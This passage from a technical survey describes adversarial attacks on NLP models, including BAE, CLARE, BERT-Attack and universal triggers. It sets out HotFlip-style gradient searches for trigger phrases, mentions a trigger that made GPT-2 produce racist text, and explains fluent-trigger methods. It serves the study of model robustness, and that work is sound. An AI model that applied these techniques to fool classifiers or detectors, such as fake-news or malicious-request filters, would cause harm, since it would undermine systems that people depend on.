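| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | TextFooler (%) | Replace (%) | Insert (%) | Either (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 96.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
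| Yelp | 95.0 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 |
| MR | 85.3 | 30.7 | 44.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 19.2 |

Only the MR figures come from a large test set. The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test sets hold 100 single sentences each, so one percentage point is one sentence. These sentences average 10 to 18 words, depending on the set, and the classifiers for these sets were trained on only 900 examples.

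When it only replaced words, BAE did less damage than TextFooler on all four datasets; its advantage came from inserting words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may not disturb a classifier that started from the same parameters. A later test of CLARE against a BERT classifier modestly supports this. The attack succeeded about as often with candidates from BERT (78.4%) as with candidates from RoBERTa (79.3%), a masked language model of the same design, but it had to change 8.3% of the words with BERT and only 6.3% with RoBERTa.

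BAE's texts read better than TextFooler's. For "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", while BAE's replacement-only version produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". BAE's sentence is natural English, and although "decent" is weaker praise than "great", it is still positive. BERT labelled it negative.

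Three people judged the sentiment of original and altered sentences from three datasets. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 90–96% of the originals, 84–85% of the sentences from BAE's replacement-only version, 79–84% of those from the version that both replaced and inserted words, and 79–83% of TextFooler's. The version with insertions still had higher sentence similarity scores than replacement alone, probably because each inserted word leaves the original ones in place. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the similarity score is a poor substitute for human judges.

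The same problem arises outside ordinary prose. *WADBERT* (2026) tests BERT-Attack on a detector of malicious web requests and reports average similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 for the altered requests on two datasets. Those scores do not show that a request still has valid syntax or carries out the attack.

### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which adds a third operation. At each position in the text, CLARE can do one of the following:

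- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as when "fantastic" becomes "amazing".
- Insert fills a new gap after the word, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words and fills the gap with one. If "New York" becomes "York", this amounts to deleting a word. CLARE merges only within noun phrases.

Let x be the original text, x̃ the text with the gap, and x̃_z the text with the word z in the gap. The candidates are the words that a masked language model finds likely enough and that keep the text similar enough:

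Z = { z : p_MLM(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ }

CLARE picks the candidate z in Z that leaves the target model with the least confidence in the correct label. It does this for all three operations at every position and keeps the most damaging edit at each position. It then applies these edits, most damaging first, until the prediction changes or it reaches a maximum number of edits. CLARE therefore ranks positions by the damage an available edit would do, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE rank them by the effect of removing the word there, without considering what could replace it.

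The thresholds are fairly loose. TextAttack gives ℓ as 0.7, measured over a window of 15 words. Its version of CLARE sets k at 0.0005 for replacements, so a word can qualify even if the language model assigns it a probability of only 1 in 2,000.

The results still depend on the thresholds. On AG News, removing the language model's probability check raised CLARE's success rate from 79.1% to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled and average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

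Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT-base on 1,000 test texts of up to 100 words from each dataset, and gave the competing attacks the same local similarity check. These are the results for AG News, where the original texts had a perplexity of 62.8:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Perplexity | Grammatical errors added per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1 | 23.3 | 331.3 | 1.43 |
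| BERT-Attack | 63.4 | 7.9 | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 | 0.17 |

On Yelp, CLARE's lead was much smaller, with a success rate of 79.7% against 77.0% for TextFooler and 71.8% for BERT-Attack. The gain in fluency also appears on newer systems. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that swaps guided by a masked language model are much more readable than gradient-guided ones and still fool the target model.

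Fluent replacements can still change a text's meaning. For the word "cybersecurity" in one news item, CLARE's candidates were "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption". All five fit a story about a government official, but they describe different jobs. About 64% of CLARE's replacements on AG News were nouns, which often carry a story's facts.

Some replacements changed a fact in the text without changing the correct label. When CLARE changed "live television" to "cable television" in a story about mobile phones, BERT reclassified the story from science and technology to business, although its topic was the same. In another case, BERT was classifying encyclopedia entries by the kind of thing they described. CLARE inserted "Mall" after the name of a clothing company, and BERT changed the label from "company" to "building", which is reasonable for something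 called a mall.

Li, Zhang and colleagues asked human judges to compare the CLARE and TextFooler versions of 300 AG News items that both had altered successfully, and collected five judgements on each pair. The judges rated CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's in 15.8%, and were undecided in the rest. For fluency and grammar, the figures were 42.5% and 8.9%. This shows that CLARE is better than TextFooler, but not that it preserves meaning. The judges also had instructions to ignore changes to names and numbers, so they would have overlooked CLARE's replacement of "Los Angeles" with "Milwaukee NEXT" in a baseball report.

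The judges chose the official topic for 68.0% of the texts altered by CLARE, 70.1% of those altered by TextFooler and 71% of the originals. CLARE therefore seems to have changed few topics, although the judges often disagreed with the official label even on the originals.

### Four attacks on the same models

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, because the same attack can perform very differently under another team's settings. TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on MR in the original experiments and 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks under the same conditions, using TextAttack's versions. They fine-tuned BERT-base on AG News and Yelp, reaching 94.57% and 97.31% accuracy. They then attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset; the Yelp reviews had fewer than 80 words.

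| Attack | Source of replacements | Limits | Success on AG News (%) | Success on Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 84.99 | 90.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 64.95 | 92.23 |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.43 | 93.47 |
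| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.27 | 31.50 |

BERT-Attack and BAE both take about 50 words from the same language model, but BERT-Attack succeeded more than five times as often on AG News and about three times as often on Yelp. The obvious difference is the sentence similarity limit. Most of the words that BERT proposes change the sentence embedding noticeably. BERT-Attack's limit of 0.2 still allows nearly all of them, so it can pick the one that most harms the prediction. BAE's limit of 0.936 leaves few candidates, and possibly none that changes the prediction.

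Other differences probably add to this. BAE masks the word before generating replacements, so its candidates are less related to the original. It measures similarity over 15 words, so one swap affects the score more than it would over a whole text. TextAttack implements only the version that replaces words, so the table doesn't show how BAE performs with insertion.

BAE's program inherited TextFooler's missing division by π, so its published threshold of 0.8 meant an angle of at most 0.2 radians between the two embeddings. TextAttack's developers converted this to 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, but their code uses that number as a cosine similarity threshold. The cosine of 0.2 radians is about 0.980, so the original check was apparently stricter than TextAttack's.

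BAE nevertheless did much better in its inventors' own tests, possibly because of an exemption for short texts. According to TextAttack's comments, the original program lowered the threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than the 15-word window, which let almost everything through. Garg and Ramakrishnan used seven datasets. Among texts BERT had classified correctly, the replacement-only version fooled it on 52–67% in the four datasets whose texts average under 12 words, compared with 20–48% in the three with longer texts. The datasets cover different tasks, so length may not be the whole explanation.

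Hauser and colleagues also tried adding TextFooler's word-similarity limit of 0.5 to the other three attacks. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.43% to 20.72% on AG News and from 93.47% to 49.53% on Yelp. BAE's fell to 0.32% and 0.41%, or about three and four texts respectively. Both attacks therefore owed most of their success to replacements that are not near-synonyms according to counter-fitted embeddings. Some of those replacements may have been fair, because the embeddings don't account for context and the limit therefore excludes words that mean the same thing only in that sentence. But when Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate individual replacements, those from BERT-Attack and BAE scored below TextFooler's.

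Li, Ma and colleagues suggested combining BERT-Attack with synonym replacement, particularly for very short texts, which give BERT little context. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which describes an attack on models that process images and text together, uses a version of this approach. The attack takes replacements from counter-fitted embeddings if they contain the word, and otherwise uses BERT-Attack's method.

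## Universal triggers: one phrase that works on any input

A word-substitution attack requires a new search for every text. To find a universal trigger, the attacker searches once, on a model they can inspect, and anyone can then use the resulting phrase without access to the model.

The idea came from image recognition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2017 that one fixed pattern, added to every image, could fool a network most of the time. Two groups applied it to text in 2019. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes both, and notes that a text, unlike an image, has no fixed size for the pattern to match. Behjati and colleagues attacked only text classifiers. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, covered more tasks and also tried to explain why triggers work. For example, they suggest that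 an attacker could add a sentence to a fake news article so that a detector classifies it as legitimate, or to a web page so that a question-answering system gives a vulgar answer.

None of the classifiers they attacked was BERT, and tests on BERT-family models came later. The sentiment models were LSTMs. For NLI they used ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA), which matches words in the hypothesis to words in the premise and ignores word order. Some versions used ELMo, a pre-BERT network that computes a word's embedding from its letters and context. They also attacked GPT-2, a transformer that generates text instead of classifying it, and found a six-token trigger that made the smallest version write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples.

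### What the search minimises

The attacker picks a target label ỹ and looks for the trigger t_adv that solves

minimise E_{x∼T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; x)) ]

Here f(t_adv; x) is the model's output for the trigger followed by the text x, and L is the loss for the target label ỹ, equal to −log of the model's confidence in that label. E is the average over texts x from a dataset T. To make the model classify positive reviews as negative, the attacker uses a set of positive reviews as T and sets ỹ to "negative".

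Suppose T holds two positive reviews. With one trigger in front, the model's confidence in "negative" is 0.05 for the first review and 0.20 for the second. The losses are 3.0 and 1.6, which average 2.3. A better trigger raises the confidences to 0.60 and 0.70, which lowers the average loss to 0.43 and flips both predictions. Because the search minimises an average, a good trigger may still fail on some texts.

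This objective does not require the trigger to be grammatical or to preserve the input's correct label. The attacker has to add any such constraint separately.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word triggers, too many to try. Wallace and colleagues narrow the search with a method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it on a classifier that reads text letter by letter. In one example, the classifier labelled a news item about the Soweto township as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a P switched the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

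HotFlip uses gradients to choose token swaps, even though tokens are discrete. Choosing a token amounts to multiplying the embedding table by a vector of zeros with a single one. The model's loss has a gradient with respect to that vector, although no text corresponds to half of one token and half of another. One forward pass and one backward pass can therefore estimate how every possible swap would change the loss, whereas measuring the changes exactly would take a separate run for each swap.

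Meaning was hard to preserve when HotFlip swapped whole words, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required a word similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they barred stop words. Under those rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the correctly classified SST sentences. A trigger doesn't need these rules because it is added alongside the original text without replacing any of it, so Wallace and colleagues could choose its words from almost the entire vocabulary.

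Let e be the embedding of the word now at some position in the trigger, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e, averaged over a batch of texts. The estimated change in loss from replacing that word with one whose embedding is e′ is

(e′ − e) · g

and the most promising replacement is the one with the lowest value. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the swap that most *raised* the loss for the correct label. Wallace and colleagues look for the one that most lowers the loss for the target label.

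Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the current embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1). The loss then falls as the first number rises, and rises with the second. The vocabulary offers three replacements:

| Candidate e′ | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 × (−2) + 1 × 1 | +1 |
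| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × (−2) + (−0.5) × 1 | −1.5 |

The search tries (1, 0) first. It still has to run the model to check whether the loss falls, because the gradient gives the slope only at the current embedding, and a swap moves some distance away, where the slope may be different. If the current loss is 2.3, the estimated loss for (1, 0) is 0.3. Running the model might give a loss of 1.9 for (1, 0) and 1.1 for (0.5, −0.5), in which case the second-ranked candidate is better.

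Errors of this kind are common. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the estimated ranking with the true one on dense retrievers, which find relevant passages by comparing embeddings. The gradient ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. These figures may not carry over exactly to sentiment classifiers, but they suggest that the estimate is good for narrowing down the candidates and poor at identifying the best one.

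### From "the the the" to a trigger

The whole search runs as follows:

1. Choose the trigger's length, fill it with the word "the", and put it in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the averaged gradient at each position and list the k replacements with the lowest estimates.
3. Go through the positions from left to right. At each one, run the model on the batch with each candidate in place, and keep the b phrases with the lowest actual loss.
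4. Take a new batch and repeat until the trigger stops improving.

Keeping several phrases in step 3 is called beam search, and b is the beam size. It can keep a word that looks second-best on its own but combines well with the next one. Wallace and colleagues used 20 candidates with a beam size of 1 for the word-level sentiment attack and 5 for reading comprehension, where they tested up to 100 phrases per position. A wider beam hardly helped against classifiers but helped a lot in reading comprehension. Testing more candidates helped a lot even with a beam size of 1, which is consistent with the top-ranked candidate often being wrong.

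The starting phrase mattered little. Starting from the token nearest the average of all embeddings gave similar results, and random restarts ended at similar losses, so a model probably has many effective triggers. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving the embedding a small step along the gradient and then choosing the nearest real word, but that converged more slowly.

The search has also been used for years for purposes other than attacking classifiers. *AutoPrompt* (2020) uses it to find words that help a language model do a task. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) uses the HotFlip estimate to find inputs that activate a chosen feature inside a model. It also describes the estimate's role in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method for optimising prompts.

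### Sentiment

An unrestricted search for a phrase that makes a classifier label negative reviews as positive would return something like "amazing", which really does make a review more positive. Wallace and colleagues therefore excluded every word in a sentiment lexicon when they searched for three-word triggers on the SST film-review sentences.

| Attack | Trigger | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
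|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2 | 29.1 |
| Negative to positive | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6 | 23.6 |

Accuracy here covers only reviews of the class under attack. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, a single word cut it to 46% and ten words cut it to 13%. The ten-word result is less striking because reviews of this kind run to about 20 words, so the trigger would make up about a third of what the model reads.

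The ELMo-based model takes individual characters as input, so Wallace and colleagues attacked it with a single made-up word of four characters. Prepending "u^{b" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and prepending "m&s~" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

These results are clearer evidence of a fault in the model than most synonym swaps are. The full review remains, and "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no opinion about the film. The opening would puzzle a reader, but the review that follows it in one of the printed examples still calls the film "thoroughly delightful".

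Not every sentiment trigger passes that test. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) report a much larger drop on positive reviews, from 93.6% to 9.6%, for a trigger they found with Wallace and colleagues' method. But the trigger was "worthless endurance useless", and "worthless" and "useless" at least partly justify a negative prediction. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but some evidently remained.

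A nonsensical phrase is also easy for a simple filter to spot, as *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out. For this reason, that paper and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) look for fluent triggers.

### Natural language inference

On SNLI, a single word in front of the hypothesis was enough. Wallace and colleagues averaged the gradients of ESIM and DA to find the triggers, and kept a third model, DA with ELMo embeddings, out of the search to test transfer. These are some of the triggers and the accuracy they left:

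| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM (%) | DA (%) | DA with ELMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | no trigger | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| | "nobody" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| | "championship" | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | no trigger | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| | "nobody" | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| | "sleeping" | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | no trigger | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
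| | "joyously" | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| | "inspiring" | 78.00 | 65.83 | 70.56 |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions, and with "championship" it labelled 98.40% of them as neutral. The triggers worked nearly as well on the model that wasn't used in the search, whereas TextFooler's altered film reviews seldom transferred.

Whether a trigger leaves the correct label unchanged is harder to judge here than in sentiment analysis. A premise describing people in a park entails "People are outdoors". Adding "sad", another trigger, changes the hypothesis to "Sad people are outdoors", which the premise no longer supports. DA labelled 94.19% of entailment examples neutral when "sad" came first, and in cases like this one neutral is the correct label. Adding "nobody" seldom produces a grammatical sentence, but a reader might well interpret the result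 as a denial.

The triggers in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* raised the same doubt in fact-checking, a task closely related to NLI. The strongest trigger for changing the model's prediction from "supports" to "refutes" cut the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) to 0.014. When the search also favored altered claims that were similar to the originals, the triggers preserved more of the meaning but were less effective.

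Still, changed meanings can't account for all of the SNLI result. People would disagree about how to label nonsense like "Championship a man is running," but DA changed its answer on practically every entailment example, whatever the premise and hypothesis were about. We would expect this if the model almost ignored the rest of the text once the trigger word appeared.

### Clues left by the people who wrote SNLI

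This is largely because of how the dataset was built. Its creators showed crowd workers an image caption and asked for three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers wrote quickly and fell into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these habits reveal about the label by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it was right about 53% of the time.

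These accidental links between words and labels are dataset artefacts. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. If a third of the hypotheses are contradictions and a word occurs only in those, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is log 3, about 1.1. A word spread evenly over the three labels has a PMI of 0. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts so that a word seen only a few times could not rank first by chance.

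The words with high PMI show how the workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, since sleeping rules out almost any activity. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the pictures show dogs. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example answer for a caption about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors".

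Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by pointwise mutual information (PMI) and checked where their triggers fell in the ranking. "Nobody" came first for contradiction, and "sleeping", "cats" and "nothing" were all above the 99.9th percentile. Among the words that pushed examples towards neutral, "winning" came first and "vacation" ranked nearly as high. A few triggers ranked much lower, such as "adoptive" at the 27th percentile.

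They then ran the test in the other direction. They took high-PMI contradiction words straight from the dataset, with no search, and prepended them to entailment examples. DA's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 3.77% with "naked" and 1.45% with "tv". The "tv" result is the most informative because "tv", unlike "no", doesn't normally turn a true hypothesis into a false one. An attacker who has the training data could find triggers like these by counting words.

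Conversely, an attacker who has the model doesn't need the data. Singla and colleagues started from a row of "the"s and used the HotFlip estimate to build texts that made a model as confident as possible in each label. They then searched for triggers as before, using 400 of these artificial texts instead of the 9,000 real examples that the earlier method used. The search again found "nobody", which worked equally well. Building only hypotheses, without premises, made little difference. The models had evidently learned the artefacts in their training data.

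A caption usually describes somebody doing something, so a hypothesis about nobody will usually be false, and a classifier that learns this will score well on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the sample is skewed, even though the artefacts don't make any single example wrong. They also show that the same models did much better on the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. DA scored 92.4% on those and 69.4% on the ones it got wrong, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. These models do use the premise, since 69.4% is far better than guessing, but many of their correct answers come from the same shortcut that "nobody" exploits.

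*Competency Problems* (2021) takes the stricter view that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature and a label is spurious, because the right answer should depend on the whole text. Data that meets this standard is hard to collect, and deleting the offending examples doesn't produce it. Gururangan and colleagues note that if you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

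The problem persists in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that labels can also be predicted from the hypotheses alone when large language models write them. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

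### Why triggers seldom produce "entailment"

SNLI has artefacts for entailment too. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" all have high PMI with that label. Yet the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found largely failed to move neutral or contradiction examples to entailment. This suggests that word associations don't fully explain how triggers work, because if they did, putting "outdoors" in front of a contradiction should make the model classify it as entailment.

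They suspect that for that label the models rely instead on how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where all the important words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. McCoy et al. trained DA, ESIM, BERT and a fourth model on MultiNLI. On pairs like these, where the overlap is misleading, all four scored below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT did best on pairs that involved only word overlap, but it still scored 0% on those with subject and object swapped.

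This shortcut also usually gives the right label in the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI examples in which full overlap correctly predicts entailment and 261 in which it does not. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

A universal trigger cannot take advantage of this. Its words are the same for every example, so most premises won't contain them, and adding them reduces the overlap. Putting "joyously" in front of contradiction examples lowered the share that DA classified as entailment from 5.10% to 0.03%, which fits this explanation. Wallace and colleagues did not test it directly, which they could have done by adding words copied from each premise.

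Overlap does not fully explain the results, because contradictions were also hard to turn into *neutral*. The most effective of the listed triggers, "impress", got DA to call only 35.99% of them neutral. Part of the reason may be that the model is right, since extra detail can make a true statement doubtful but rarely stops a false one from being false. If the caption says that two dogs are running, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, and it is still false if "joyously" is added.

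Singla and colleagues found the same resistance, with ESIM's accuracy on contradictions falling only from 79% to between 64% and 68%. One sentence in their discussion appears to swap the entailment and contradiction labels. They write that entailment words cut accuracy on contradiction examples from 91% to under 10%, but 91% is their baseline for entailment examples, and the words include "nap".

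### Planting an answer in reading comprehension

In SQuAD, the model answers a question by picking a span of words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each of four types of question and searched for words to put around it, leaving the answer itself unchanged. They put the resulting string in front of every paragraph and counted the attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the planted answer. For "why" questions, the string was "why how; known because: to kill american people."

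The main target was BiDAF, a reading model built on LSTMs. The table gives success rates for the trigger, the planted answer alone, and the planted answer surrounded by words that often occur near answers to that type of question. The last column gives the trigger's success rate when the question contains only its question word.

| Question | Planted answer | Answer alone (%) | With associated words (%) | Trigger (%) | Trigger, question word only (%) |
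|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | "to kill american people" | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |
| Who | "donald trump" | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 | 100 |
| When | "january 2014" | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 100 |
| Where | "new york" | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 | 100 |

These are plain errors, because the paragraph still contains the right answer and the nonsense in front of it isn't a plausible alternative. How much the words around the target answer add to the attack depends on the type of question. For "when" questions, a date alone in front of the paragraph fooled BiDAF 28.6% of the time. For "why" questions, nearly all of the effect came from the surrounding words. Those words also work with other target answers. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger unchanged, the success rate rose to 49.2%.

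The triggers transferred unevenly. On a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, the "why" trigger did better (49.7%) than on the model it was built for, but the "who" trigger reached only 4.2%. Searching for triggers on two BiDAF models at once helped in most cases, and raised the "where" trigger from 5.9% to 30.7% on the ELMo version.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, that the trigger can make a model answer "to kill american people" to 72% of "why" questions. That result comes from the ELMo version, after Wallace and colleagues shortened the trigger by removing tokens one at a time and querying that model to see which removals helped. An attacker would need query access to do this.

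Word associations explain less here than they do in SNLI. The "why" trigger contains "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before answers to "why" questions, but it also contains "how", which never occurs there. Wallace and colleagues built 20 strings for each question type from the ten most strongly associated words, and the best of them did little better than the planted answer alone, except on "who" questions. Word order also matters. Shuffling the words around the answer cut the average success of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, though that of the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

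Wallace and colleagues put more weight on type matching, in which a model picks any phrase of the right kind, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". They cite *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) for the finding that a model's answers often stay the same when the question is cut to its question word. In one example from that paper, a paragraph about hackers at Sony Pictures contains only one date, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. Across SQuAD, however, type matching alone gets few questions right. BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 67.9% of full questions but only 7.0% of questions cut to their first word.

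This affects how to read the last column of the table. A paragraph has no correct answer to the one-word question "Who?", and a name right beside the word "who" is as good a choice as any. People could not answer it either. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a question about a football team that people could no longer answer once "Broncos" was removed, while the model stayed as confident as before. The success rates of 96% to 100% still show that BiDAF treats the trigger as an excellent match for the question type. With the full question, the rate is between 32% and 48%, so more than half the time the rest of the question steered the model away from the planted answer.

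## Fluent triggers, and triggers against transformers

The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" are rare. According to *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, they have an average frequency of 14 in SST, compared with about 6,700 for the words of an ordinary review, so a filter could reject any text that opens with a run of rare words.

People may be less likely to object to a trigger, at least in longer texts. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, used three-token triggers to cut a fake-news detector's accuracy to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. They then asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles from 1 to 10. A trigger at the end lowered the average rating from 8.2 to 7.5 for 100-word articles and from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word ones, and made no difference at 250 words. But someone can find an article readable and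 still notice three stray words at the end.

### Searching through a text generator

Song, Yu and colleagues, who made the frequency count, look for fluent triggers by searching over the input of a text generator instead of over words. Their generator is an adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sentence from that vector. ARAE adds a network that learns to turn random numbers into vectors like the encoder's. After training, a list of random numbers n yields a phrase t:

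z = Generator(n), t = Decoder(z)

The attack puts t in front of a batch of texts that share a correct label y, and moves n in the direction that raises the classifier's loss for that label:

n ← Π[ n + η ∇ₙ L(F(t; x), y) ]

Here η is the step size, and Π pulls n back whenever it moves more than a distance of 10 from its starting point. Without that limit, n can drift far from the inputs the generator was trained on, and the phrases turn into gibberish. The decoder picks discrete words, which would normally block the gradient, so Song and colleagues use a standard workaround that treats the choice as continuous when computing the gradient.

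They take 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starts and keep the phrase with the lowest value of m₁ + 0.05 m₂. Here m₁ is the attacked model's accuracy with the phrase added, and m₂ is the phrase's average loss per token under GPT-2, which is lower for more probable text. For example, a phrase that reduces accuracy to 10% and has a GPT-2 loss of 9 would score 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. A phrase that reduces accuracy only to 15% but has a loss of 6.5 would be preferred, because its score is 0.15 + 0.325 = 0.475.

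Choosing triggers for fluency weakened the attack very little. On negative reviews, the eight-word trigger chosen this way reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8.55%, while choosing by accuracy alone would have reduced it to 7.68%. Attack strength and fluency were practically uncorrelated among the 256 candidates.

The targets were an LSTM for SST and ESIM for SNLI. The table shows their accuracy under attack by three-word triggers. "Random" means the best of 256 phrases that ARAE produced without any search, and "gradient search" is the method of Wallace and colleagues, which does not account for fluency.

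| Texts attacked | No trigger (%) | Fluent trigger | Fluent (%) | Random (%) | Gradient search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive | 89.00 | "but neither the" | 43.01 | 54.46 | 18.92 |
| SST, negative | 82.57 | "combined energy efficiency" | 19.96 | 66.78 | 9.10 |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.76 | "he was jailed" | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.52 | "there is no" | 2.52 | 11.59 | 0.06 |
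| SNLI, contradiction | 79.83 | "he could leave" | 54.56 | 58.02 | 47.20 |

"Combined energy efficiency" has nothing to do with a film's quality, so a classifier that labels a bad review positive because of it has clearly made an error. Both searches excluded words listed in a sentiment lexicon, but the lexicon had gaps. For example, the gradient search's trigger for negative reviews, "vividly riveting soar", contains "riveting", which is praise.

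The SNLI results are weaker evidence. Like "sad" in the previous section, "he was jailed" adds a claim that the caption may not support, so "entailment" may no longer be the correct label. A nonsense word adds no such claim, so in NLI a more fluent trigger is also more likely to change the correct label. The random column also shows that attacking entailment examples hardly requires a search, which is consistent with the SNLI artefacts described in the previous section.

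Song and colleagues also asked crowd workers how natural the texts were. Workers compared fluent triggers with those from the gradient search, and judged the fluent one more natural in 77.8% of responses and the other in 10.9%. When both triggers were attached to a review or hypothesis, the figures were 61.2% and 21.7%. Judging single texts, workers called 44.3% of those with fluent triggers natural, compared with 22.8% of those with gradient-search triggers and 83.1% of unaltered texts. So the fluent triggers are harder to spot, but about half of the responses still called the texts containing them unnatural. The workers did not say which label the altered texts deserved.

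### Filtering the ordinary search for grammar

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues keep the gradient search and add two filters, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*. The paper came out in 2026 but cites nothing later than 2021, and it does not name the architecture of the sentiment classifier it attacks. The first filter accepts only three-word phrases that match common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The second penalises phrases that GPT-2 finds improbable. The search looks for the phrase with the highest value of

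classifier loss − 0.00005 × perplexity + 5

The 5 is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect the choice of phrase. Perplexity ranged from 0 to 100,000, so the penalty ranges from 0 to 5, which is roughly the range of the classifier's loss. A phrase with a perplexity of 20,000 loses one point.

The abstract reports that accuracy on positive SST reviews fell to 0.04. These are the results in percent, with simpler attacks for comparison:

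| How they chose the trigger | For positive reviews | Accuracy (%) | For negative reviews | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0 | | 89.3 |
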